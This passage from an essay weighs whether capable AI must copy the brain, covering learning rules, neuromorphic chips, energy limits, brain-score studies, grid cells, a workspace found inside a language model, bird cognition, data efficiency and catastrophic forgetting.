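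The method succeeds partly because it stays close to backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues nudge the output only slightly towards the right answer, and as the nudge shrinks, the weight changes get closer to those backpropagation would make. This is good evidence that a rule using local information can work nearly as well as backpropagation on images, but it gives no reason to think that switching to such a rule would make AI more capable.

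### A rule that might be better

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, do claim that the brain has a better learning rule than backpropagation, which they call prospective configuration. The network first finds the pattern of activity it should have had, then changes its weights to make that pattern more likely.

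They illustrate it with a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day the bear smells the salmon but cannot hear the water, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation weakens the shared connections that lead from the sight of the river to both expectations, so the bear will also expect the smell of salmon less strongly next time. In prospective configuration, activity in the shared part falls first. This would leave the expectation of the smell too weak, so the network strengthens the connection that leads to it.

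In simulations, this rule learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer network, and its advantage grew as networks got deeper. It also outperformed backpropagation when the network had few examples, had to learn several tasks in turn, or had to update after each experience. Animals face all of these conditions, and AI handles some of them comparatively poorly.

Song and colleagues criticise the tiny nudges that make such networks imitate backpropagation, because they think the benefits come from letting activity change substantially first. However, Kerjan and colleagues found that on one set of small pictures, nudging did about as well as setting the output directly, and on a reduced version of ImageNet it did much better. This isn't a direct test of Song and colleagues' view, since Kerjan and colleagues did not examine learning from single experiences or from several tasks in turn.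 The advantages Song and colleagues report would be much stronger evidence if someone reproduced them in a network as large as a language model.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularize backpropagation and worked on both the 2018 tests and the 2020 proposal, has suggested that the brain's learning rule may be worse than backpropagation. He observed in 2023 that language models hold far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections. Because they are also trained on far more text than any person reads, the comparison shows that backpropagation is good at storing knowledge in few connections, but not that it learns more from each example.

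### Spiking language models and neuromorphic chips

Ordinary chips keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. Neuromorphic chips put the two together, as neurons do, and compute only when a spike arrives. Intel's Loihi 2 is the best-known example. The energy savings depend on most units being silent most of the time, so engineers must design or adapt networks to suit the chip.

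Some language models now work this way. The *SpikingBrain Technical Report* (2025), from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters that roughly matched open transformers. The group made them by converting an existing transformer and continuing its training on about 150 billion tokens. In the smaller model, about 69% of the possible signals were silent. Given an input of four million tokens, it produced its first output token more than 100 times as fast as a standard transformer, but mainly because it used a form of attention that needs less computation, not because of the spikes. The models ran on conventional graphics processors, so the energy savings from spiking were estimates for other hardware.

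In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Steven Abreu, Sumit Bam Shrestha and colleagues ran a language model on a neuromorphic chip. The model had 370 million parameters, which makes it thousands of times smaller than Kimi K2. In preliminary results, it produced text up to three times as fast as a comparable transformer on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. The adapted model was about as accurate as the original.

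Both projects aimed to make an existing kind of model more efficient while keeping its ability. Dehghani (2017) had already observed in *Design of the Artificial* that neuromorphic designers mostly pursue the brain's energy efficiency. He doubts that imitating neurons alone will produce general intelligence, and thinks the brain's organisation at many scales matters more.

Engineers are also giving up the all-or-nothing spike where it hinders their designs. Fellous and colleagues describe "spike as packet" schemes, in which each signal carries a multi-bit number. These designs keep the brain's sparse communication, in which units send signals only when there is information to transmit. If sparse communication turns out to be the source of the savings, spikes are only one way to achieve them.

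### When energy limits capability

Fellous and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A 20-watt brain could run on that for 285,000 years. Spread over three months, that electricity averages 23 megawatts, the same power that 1.2 million brains use.

Electricity is nevertheless a small part of the training cost. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, 50 gigawatt-hours cost $2.5 million, while the total for such a model is hundreds of millions of dollars by the same workshop report's figures. At present prices, a model with the brain's energy efficiency would be only slightly cheaper to train unless it also needed fewer chips.

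Energy could become a limit because of how much power a site can obtain. Suppose training computation continues to grow 3.6-fold a year and chips do 40% more computation per unit of energy each year, roughly the trend that Epoch AI has measured. The power needed then grows by a factor of

3.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.6 a year

Starting from 23 megawatts, the power needed for a training run would reach 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors, in a little more than six years. A design that used a hundredth of the energy would delay that by about five years. If nobody could supply more power, further growth in computation would have to come from more efficient machines. The brain would be an obvious place to look for ideas, but better ordinary chips or algorithms could also save energy.

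A machine that carries its own power reaches the limit much sooner. A battery that holds one kilowatt-hour could run a brain for 50 hours, but it could run a one-kilowatt computer for only one hour, with nothing left for the motors. A robot can send harder problems to a data centre, but not when it has to react at once. The reflex that steadies a person's eyes takes about 10 milliseconds, and a signal through optical fibre takes that long just to travel to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back. Energy efficiency therefore limits what small robots can do when they must act quickly.

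### Is the brain a programmable computer?

Brette denies that brains are programmable because he sees nothing that could program them. Evolution has no purpose, and it does not set synaptic weights, because genes specify proteins and influence development but contain no map of the connections. The brain does not program itself either, since synapses change through particular biological processes that a cat cannot use to turn itself into a chess player.

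He also criticises a common inference from mathematics. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that a network of simple on-or-off neurons can carry out any logical function if someone chooses the right connections. Brette replies that a pile of transistors is not a computer, even though it too could compute anything if someone wired it correctly. The proof depends on treating connections as settings that an outsider can choose freely, and activity as what changes by itself. In a brain, no outsider chooses the connections, and they change along with the activity as part of the same process.

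The strongest reply uses Brette's own definition, under which a system is programmable if a user can give it instructions that make it behave in a certain way. People can follow written instructions. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job title for clerks who carried out long calculations step by step from a list of rules. A patient clerk with enough paper could run any program. Brette is probably right that nobody can set a brain's synapses at will, but a whole person is programmable by his definition.

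Even if the reply failed, Brette's conclusion would have little bearing on what machines can do. Computers can forecast storms although storms are not computers, and a machine could likewise do what brains do even if brains are not machines of the same kind. His argument is stronger against the assumption that AI must keep its weights and its activity separate. Most language models keep them separate, but engineers chose this design, and a program can just as well update its weights while it runs.

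## Whether capable systems come to resemble brains

Even if AI needs some feature of the brain, engineers may not have to build it in, because a network may develop it during training if the task requires it. Image-recognition networks, for example, learn to detect edges in their first layers and more complicated shapes in later ones, much as the visual cortex does, although engineers don't specify which patterns to detect.

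Hammond (2026), in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, gives a general reason to expect such convergence. He treats learning as compression, in which a learner reduces a large amount of experience to something much shorter. Only a few of the many ways to do this work well, so good learners should end up alike. Because the brain is very efficient, he expects networks trained in a similar enough environment to arrive at brain-like solutions. His essay is mainly about consciousness, but the argument applies equally to abilities.

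The argument that capable systems will come to resemble brains depends on several assumptions. The learners must share a preference for simple solutions, as Hammond says, and their data must have the same underlying structure. Hammond thinks the data do, because pictures, text and other data all come from one world with its own regularities. The brain must also be close to the best solution, or at least have the same faults as the networks. Evolution does not guarantee that it is close to the best, since Walters and colleagues found that many birds' wings fall well short of the best shapes. Finally, a feature that keeps appearing may be only the easiest solution to find, rather than the only one that works.

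Language models are a special case because they learn from text that people wrote. Hammond sees this as a further reason for convergence, since the best way to predict what people write is to model the process that produced it. But if a language model resembles a person because it has learned to imitate people, the resemblance does not show that every system with the same abilities would need to resemble people.

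Čevora thinks the similarities come from design decisions. Neuroscientists had long known that the visual cortex is layered, and image-recognition networks have a similar design, so he thinks nobody should be surprised when the two match. In his view, conclusive evidence would be brain-like behaviour in a system that nobody had explicitly designed to produce it.

If AI systems come to resemble brains as they grow more capable, that would be a reason to expect further training to produce some of the abilities they still lack.

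### Predicting brain recordings

Researchers usually measure resemblance by testing how well a network's internal activity predicts activity in a brain. Volunteers read sentences in a scanner, and the researchers run the same sentences through the network. For each small region of the brain, they then look for the weights that give the best fit in

predicted response to sentence s = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + … + wₙxₙ(s) + b

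where xᵢ(s) is the activity of the network's unit i when it processes the sentence. They fit the weights on most of the sentences and test the predictions on the rest. The result is often called a brain score:

brain score = r ÷ r_max

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses, and r_max is an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. Researchers can calculate r_max from how well some volunteers' responses predict another's.

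In *The neural architecture of language*, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings from about 20 people. Two sets came from brain scanners and one from electrodes on the surface of patients' brains. The best models scored close to 100% on two of the sets but much lower on the third, recorded while people listened to stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to score higher, but skill at other language tasks was not linked to higher scores. The researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes the brain's language system too.

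Because r_max was only about 0.32 in the largest set, a model with a score of 100% accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the measured responses (0.32² ≈ 0.10). Two systems could match this closely and still differ a great deal.

The score can also be high for uninteresting reasons. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same three sets of recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). A scanner's signal drifts slowly, so sentences read within a few seconds of each other get similar responses. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into fitting and test sets, which put sentences read close together in both sets. With this method, a feature that recorded only which sentences were close together in time predicted brain responses better than the language models did.

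Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighbouring sentences together and focused on a dataset in which people read short passages. They found that networks with random weights predicted nothing beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage could predict. These networks had earlier done surprisingly well on the dataset, which seemed to suggest that the transformer's design was already brain-like. Most of the trained models' score came from length, position and the meanings of individual words, and only a small remainder came from the way context and sentence structure affect meaning.

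There is some resemblance between language models and the brain, because both respond to the meanings of words. But any system that handles language well has to do this, so it would show the same resemblance whether or not it worked like a brain in other respects.

### Does the resemblance keep growing?

If a task requires brain-like features, systems that perform it better should be more brain-like. For a while this seemed true of vision. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region that responds to whole objects.

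Drew Linsley and colleagues (2023) found that the trend had since reversed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* reports three experiments in which the networks most accurate on ImageNet predicted this region worse than less accurate networks did. Maps of the monkeys' neural activity showed that the networks had come to rely on different parts of the pictures from those the neurons responded to. Linsley and colleagues corrected this by also training networks to use the parts that people find important. Networks can therefore be highly accurate with or without brain-like vision.

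Other researchers have found a plateau instead of a decline. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) compared more than 600 vision networks. As the networks grew, their choices kept becoming more like those of primates, but their ability to predict the activity of neurons levelled off. However, Joséphine Raugel and colleagues (2025) studied a family of networks that learned from unlabelled pictures, and found that larger size and longer training both increased the resemblance to human brain recordings. Training on pictures of scenes people usually see also helped. The training task and data evidently affect whether better networks are also more brain-like.

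The results for language are also mixed. In 2023 Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth reported that predictions of brain scans improved steadily as language models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. But a larger model also has more units, which gives the regression that predicts the scans more inputs. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, including Schrimpf, controlled for this in *From Language to Cognition* (2025). They tested models of eight sizes at 34 points during training and found that size no longer reliably predicted brain scores. Scores rose while the models were learning the rules of language. Once the models surpassed human proficiency, further gains in predicting words no longer correlated with being more brain-like.

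The studies offer an explanation that leaves room for convergence. The scores covered only the brain's language network, which seems to deal mostly with words and grammar, while people use other regions for reasoning and general knowledge. A model that improves at reasoning might become more like those other regions, but scores for the language network can't show whether it does. The studies do count against the expectation that every gain in ability brings AI closer to the brain.

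### Grid cells

A brain score summarises thousands of units. Researchers can also test for convergence by checking whether a network develops units that behave like one well-known kind of brain cell.

In 2005 researchers in the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in rats. A grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Adding three waves at 60 degrees to each other produces such a pattern:

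g(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x)

Here x is the animal's position, and the three vectors k have the same length, which sets the distance between the peaks. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help an animal track its position from its own speed and turns, a skill called path integration.

Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a network on this skill. The network received a simulated rat's speed and turns and had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which each fire at one location, and of cells that signal head direction. Of 512 units in one layer, 129 developed grid-like patterns. When the group connected this network to a program that searched mazes for a goal, the program navigated better than versions without the network and took shortcuts when they became available. These results seemed to be good evidence that navigation requires grid cells.

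Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the design, to track their position, a task called path integration. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those developed grid-like units.

Whether a network developed grids depended heavily on the output it had to produce. Networks that had to give their position as coordinates did not develop them. Those that did typically had to predict place cells that were active at one location and suppressed in a ring around it. The activity of such cells varies mostly at one spatial scale, which depends on the width of the ring. In the formula, this target favours one length of k, so the researchers' choice of ring did much to determine the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that real place cells do not show this pattern.

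Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the earlier models, replied that their mathematical theory predicts which designs produce grids, so the failure of other designs to do so is no surprise. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it means that the task alone is not enough to produce grids. The percentages also depend on which designs Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and their networks worked in small, simple spaces. The experiments rule out only the claim that path integration itself requires grid cells, which might still be necessary for an animal that has to remember many large places with unreliable neurons.

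### A workspace inside a language model

A recent case comes closer to the evidence Čevora asked for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe, control and reason with some of what happens in their brains, but not other processes, such as those that keep them upright. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and in parallel. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. Neuroscientists developed the theory to explain consciousness, but it is also a claim about how a system can use one piece of information for many purposes.

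Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They did this by averaging the derivative

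∂h_final ÷ ∂h_layer

over a thousand texts, where h_layer is the activity at a given layer and h_final the activity at the last one. They call the part of the activity that consists of a few such patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of derivatives like this.

The method finds patterns for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues tested five properties to see whether the model also uses these patterns for anything else.

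- Report. They asked the model to think of a sport and name it. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".
- Control. They told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. The patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared at successive layers, although neither number was in the output.
- Reasoning. Replacing an unspoken intermediate step changed the answer. With "spider" in place of "ant", the model gave the number of legs as eight.
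- Flexible use. The same replacement could change the answers to many different questions about a concept.
- Selectivity. In a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language that the model named, and also the author it gave as an example, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In a broader experiment, researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each position across a range of layers. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed.

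The J-space also has some of the structure the theory describes. It is active from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. About 25 patterns are active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Later parts of the network amplify them up to about ten times as strongly as random patterns, which fits the idea of a broadcast.

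These experiments are more informative than brain scores because the researchers changed the activity and observed the effect. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, reproduced the core results in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. His report appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

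The same collection includes a response by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible processing, one on which brains and machines converge. They also point out that the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while signals in a transformer pass through the layers only once for each token. In the brain, information also enters the workspace suddenly and in competition with other information. In the model, an ambiguous input does resolve to one interpretation at about the layer where the workspace begins, but it is unclear how closely this matches what happens in a brain.

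Patrick Butlin and three colleagues are more cautious. They accept that the model has a privileged set of concepts it can report and reason with, but do not think the experiments conclusively show a single workspace. The theory requires separate specialised processors, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find any. Butlin and colleagues add that the method selects patterns for their effect on the model's output, so the patterns' wide effects inside the model are less surprising.

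Nobody designed the J-space, but engineers did choose to give transformers a shared list of numbers at each position, which every layer reads and adds to. This arrangement makes it easy for a common store of information to develop. The model also learned from human writing, which records a great deal of step-by-step reasoning.

Nanda gives a reason to expect such a store that has nothing to do with brains. A network that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass has to represent the 7 somewhere, and if many circuits may need the result, keeping it in a standard form is efficient. If this is right, the task requires holding intermediate results where other processes can use them. The brain's loops and long-range connections are one mechanism for performing that function.

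In one experiment, removing the J-space damaged the model's answers to mathematics problems much less when it could write out its working, probably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text. A system could therefore need a workspace to solve some problems silently, but still solve them without one by writing out its working.

### Crows and parrots

Mammals and birds offer a comparison that does not depend on machines. Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the neocortex, a six-layered sheet on the outside of the brain. Birds have no such sheet, and the corresponding part of their forebrain, the pallium, consists mostly of clusters of cells. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago.

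Some birds nevertheless reason well. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik described a New Caledonian crow called Betty that bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food. Researchers later saw wild New Caledonian crows bending twigs, so Betty may not have invented the technique on the spot. A 2020 experiment by Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor is harder to explain as habit. They showed keas, a kind of parrot, two jars of tokens. Some tokens earned food and others didn't, and the mix differed between the jars. When a person took a token from each jar and kept it hidden, the birds tended to choose the hand that had reached into the jar with the higher proportion of food tokens, even when both jars held the same number of them.

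Neuron counts help explain how such small brains manage this. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted the neurons of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds have, on average, about twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. A macaw has a brain the size of a walnut but more forebrain neurons than a macaque, whose brain is the size of a lemon.

Bird brains are wired more like mammalian brains than they appear to be. Martin Stacho and colleagues (2020) traced nerve fibres in the brains of pigeons and barn owls. In the sensory areas, they found fibres crossing at right angles, in an arrangement much like the layers and columns of the mammalian cortex.

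Birds and mammals could have inherited this arrangement from their common ancestor or evolved it separately. Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 examined this by comparing cells and their genes. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that the neurons of corresponding sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice form in different places, at different times and with different active genes, and concluded that the circuits evolved separately. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues mapped the cells of the chicken pallium. They found that inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, had changed little since the common ancestor, while many excitatory neurons, which activate other cells, had diverged. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues compared the DNA that controls genes in each type of cell. They also found that inhibitory neurons were very similar, and that some excitatory neurons in birds resembled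 those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

Bird brains are good evidence against the claim that reasoning requires a six-layered cortex. If Rueda-Alaña and colleagues are right, bird brains also support the convergence argument, because circuits that do the same work in a similar way evolved twice.

But this evidence does little to show whether reasoning depends on particular cells, chemistry or bodies. Birds and mammals both have spiking neurons with dendrites, synapses that change with experience, glia and dopamine. Crows and people also grow up in a physical world where they have to find food. They inherited most of these features from a common ancestor, so sharing them does not show whether reasoning requires them. Crows have the same kinds of parts as people in a different arrangement. Only machines such as language models, which are made of different parts, can show how much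 the biological ones matter.

### Birds do not run on jet fuel

People sometimes argue in the other direction, from similar behaviour to a similar mechanism. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language, which holds that children are born with much of what they need to learn grammar. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) replies that the success of language models is little evidence of how people learn or use language. Similarly, we know how to build jets but not birds, and the fact that both fly does not show that they are powered in the same way.

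They also borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin. Two clocks look identical and show the same time, but one is digital inside and the other is mechanical. Someone who has opened only the digital clock would be wrong to conclude that the other is digital too. The faulty inference has the form

if two systems share a mechanism, they behave alike; they behave alike; therefore they share a mechanism

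and it fails because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Good performance can still support the idea of a shared mechanism if there are other reasons to believe in one.

Mistakes often reveal more than successes about how a system works. Children learning English, German or Spanish give irregular verbs a regular ending 5% to 10% of the time, as in "feeled". They make the opposite mistake, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing", far less often. Kodner and colleagues report that after decades of improvement, neural networks trained on such verbs still did not reproduce this pattern, even when their overall accuracy was high. Similarly, Linsley and colleagues found that vision networks named objects correctly but relied on different parts of the picture than people do.

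The reply about jet fuel is correct, but it does not support the view that AI must copy the brain. A language model is poor evidence about how people think, but its differences from people are also poor evidence that it will fail, as in Kokotajlo's comparison of birds and aeroplanes. Unusual mistakes matter more for human-level AI than for a system that designs drugs, which does not need to know the past tense of "wing".

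## Learning from little data, learning continually, and having a body

When people name something that AI still lacks, they usually mean an ability rather than a part of the brain. A language model needs far more text than a child does, its weights stop changing when training ends, and it has no body. Each gap raises four questions: whether the missing thing is a function or only one mechanism for achieving a function, whether transformative AI needs it, whether something else could supply it, and whether the gap is closing.

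### How many words a child needs

Data efficiency is a function rather than a mechanism. Children clearly have more of it than machines do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the report on a 2023 contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimates that children can learn language from fewer than 100 million words. Language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

Leading models now train on even more. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. Someone who heard 25,000 words a day would need more than a million years to hear that many.

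The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Kimi K2 also learned programming, medicine and several languages. The BabyLM contest allows a fairer comparison because it fixes the amount of training text at 10 million words in one division and 100 million in another. Its best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

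The best network scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, according to a review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. Individual adults score about 90%, and the combined judgements of several adults score 96%. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do.

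Ten times as much text cut the error rate from 19% to 14%. If errors kept falling at that rate, a network would match individual adults after about 1.3 billion words, but would need more than a trillion to match their combined judgement. Two results are too few for a forecast, but they show how much the gap depends on whether networks are compared with individual adults or with their combined judgement.

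Networks do much worse on some constructions that linguists have long argued about. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a child moves the second "is" to the front. Children never move the first, which would give "is the boy who smiling is happy?" They hear few sentences that could teach them this, and Chomsky took such cases as evidence for his view that much of grammar is inborn. Bazin and colleagues report that networks trained on up to 100 million words do barely better than guessing on such questions.

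Progress under these limits is slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the November 2025 round, which used the previous year's winning design as the baseline. When trained on 10 million words, the best new entry scored 58.3 on a set of language tasks, and the best version of the old design scored 57.3. With 100 million words, the best new entry scored 58.4, below the old design's 63.0. Some networks did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they all fell short of people on tests of understanding.

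Bazin and colleagues argue that even these results overstate how well networks learn from little data, because most networks go through the text several times. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The objection is reasonable, but the brain may also make extra passes by replaying memories during sleep.

Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first round that networks can learn robust generalisations about language from the amount of text a person encounters, though not yet by mechanisms that people plausibly use. This conclusion seems right for everyday grammar, but not for harder constructions.

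### Why children need less

Evolution may have given children a head start. Fellous and colleagues point out that the genome specifies brain areas and an overall pattern of connections, and that the visual cortex has edge detectors before it learns any particular task. They would like AI training to start from a structure grown from a compact set of rules rather than from random weights.

But training on a large amount of text can also help a language model learn quickly when it is later used. A model that sees a few examples of a new task in its input can often do the task immediately, without changing its weights. Charpentier and colleagues found that networks trained on BabyLM's small budgets lack this ability, and cite earlier work in which the circuits behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Modern language models' use of data looks much less wasteful if their training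 is counted as a substitute for evolution rather than for childhood.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that evolution fully explains why people can learn from so little data. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI models generalise far worse than people do. Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, but it can't have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. People still learn these subjects from comparatively few examples, so Sutskever suspects that they have a better way of learning.

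A further possibility is that children get more data than the word count suggests. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second,

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is of the same order as all the text used to train a large language model. By this measure, children are not especially efficient. However, much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently. Sight can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

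The BabyLM contest has tried to reproduce some of these advantages. It invited teams to train networks on pictures with captions, but no entry beat the organisers' own networks in 2024 or 2025. It also let teams train networks using a larger model as a teacher. In the best such entry, the network continued a story and the teacher scored the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. That network scored 54.4 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best network trained only on text.

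These are weak tests, since the organisers supplied the pictures in a form that may have limited what networks could learn. But the kind of text also makes surprisingly little difference. In one experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as networks trained on the same number of words from Wikipedia. Children may be using something in conversation that these networks cannot detect, such as who is speaking to them.

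### Jobs that offer little practice

Kokotajlo constructed an argument about data efficiency to show what a good argument about a missing feature would look like. Its first half is that transformative AI would have to do work such as managing corporations, leading armies, designing chips and writing papers on AI theory. Call centres and lorry driving provide plenty of data, but automating them would not transform the world. If an AI learned to manage a company more slowly than a person does, then by the time the AI had enough experience, the world would have changed or the AI would have made many expensive mistakes.

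The second half of the argument is that the problem will last for decades. Researchers have already worked on it that long. Larger networks learn more from each example, but on the current trend they would still learn less efficiently than people even if they became several orders of magnitude larger. An automated search for a better method might need as many generations as evolution did. Nothing suggests that efficient learning requires a network the size of a brain, so if engineers can't achieve it in small networks, they probably won't soon achieve it in large ones.

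Kokotajlo remained unpersuaded because he had not checked the argument's claims, and some of them seemed false to him.

Language models apply what they learned elsewhere to new jobs, whereas the first half assumes that a system has to learn each job by doing it. Fellous and colleagues, who are critical of current AI, accept that it passes professional exams, writes working programs and solves open problems in mathematics. Open problems have no published solutions to memorise, so some general skill must carry over.

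Mathematics, chip design and much of AI research also offer more practice than Kokotajlo assumes. A computer can check a formal proof, simulate a chip or rerun an experiment, and developers can train a model on the results of millions of attempts. A chief executive, by contrast, can't rerun a merger, makes only a few major decisions a year, and sometimes waits years to learn whether one was right.

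The argument is therefore still plausible when applied to running a company, but AI could be transformative as a research tool without being able to run one.

Copying could also make up for slow learning. If 10,000 copies of a system each worked in a different firm for a month, they would collect more than 800 years of experience. Makers of self-driving cars already pool experience from whole fleets. But with present methods, it is hard to combine what all the copies have learned into one network without damaging what that network learned earlier.

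### Why new learning overwrites old

A tiny network shows the difficulty. It has two weights and computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Its first task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. Starting from zero, training raises both weights to 1. Its second task is to answer 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Training on the second task alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ has no effect on the answer when x₂ is 0. The network now answers 1 on the first task, which it used to get right.

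The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2 would solve both tasks, and training would reach them if it alternated between the tasks. A large network has the same problem with billions of weights, most of which contribute to many skills. Researchers call the loss of earlier skills during later training catastrophic forgetting.

According to a 1995 theory by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly, the brain avoids this by dividing the work between the hippocampus and the cortex. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records single episodes quickly. Only a few of its cells are active at a time, so different memories overlap very little. The cortex learns slowly and picks up what many episodes have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent episodes to the cortex, which can then absorb them gradually among older memories. Replay would thus help the cortex in the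 same way that alternating between tasks helps the tiny network.

Henry Molaison's case shows how much depends on this system. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, and he needed care for the rest of his life. He still remembered much of his earlier life, conversed normally and did as well as before on intelligence tests. He could even improve at drawing while looking in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising.

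Molaison's case suggests that a system can reason well in the moment without forming long-term memories, but that it could not do most jobs unaided. Human-level AI must be able to learn continually in some form, since a capable person gets better at a job over months and years. The hippocampus is one mechanism for this kind of learning. Transformative AI may not need continual learning at all if each piece of work is short enough to finish before the system forgets anything.

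### Notes in place of memory

Language models already have several substitutes for continual learning. Their context window, the amount of text they can take into account at once, has grown from thousands of tokens to millions. Other software can search a collection of documents and add the relevant ones to the input. A model can also write notes to a file and read them later. Its developers can train it further or replace it with a new one.

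Fellous and colleagues call such methods workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning." Retrieving a document does not change the model's weights, a context window is empty at the start of each session, and further training can damage what the model learned earlier.

Whether this matters depends on what the model has to remember. A written note is more reliable than most people's memory for a customer's address. Notes are much less useful for a skill such as playing the violin, which nobody learns by reading about earlier lessons, even in detail.

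Long contexts also fill up. A million tokens are about 750,000 words, or a month of language for someone who hears 25,000 words a day. Once the context is full, a model has to summarise or discard something, possibly before it is clear which details will matter.

Retraining is a slow kind of continual learning. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra little more than two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a model's knowledge does not have to be very old. But a new general model does not include what its predecessor learned in private use at one firm.

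### Attempts to cure forgetting

Richard Sutton thinks that these substitutes miss the point. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, about Oak Lab, the company the two have founded, he says it would once have made no sense to speak of "continual" learning, because all learning is continual. He and Javed base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world contains many other minds and is vastly more complicated than any one of them. Whatever a system knows must therefore be a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

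They apply the same reasoning to artificial training data. Using it to teach a drone to navigate by echoes, like a bat, would require experts to build a simulation of how echoes behave. A drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for that simulation.

The interview's introduction reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backpropagation. The published evidence concerns a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks rather than forgetting old ones. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. With ordinary training, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task. Continual backpropagation, which resets a few little-used units at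 a time, prevented this decline.

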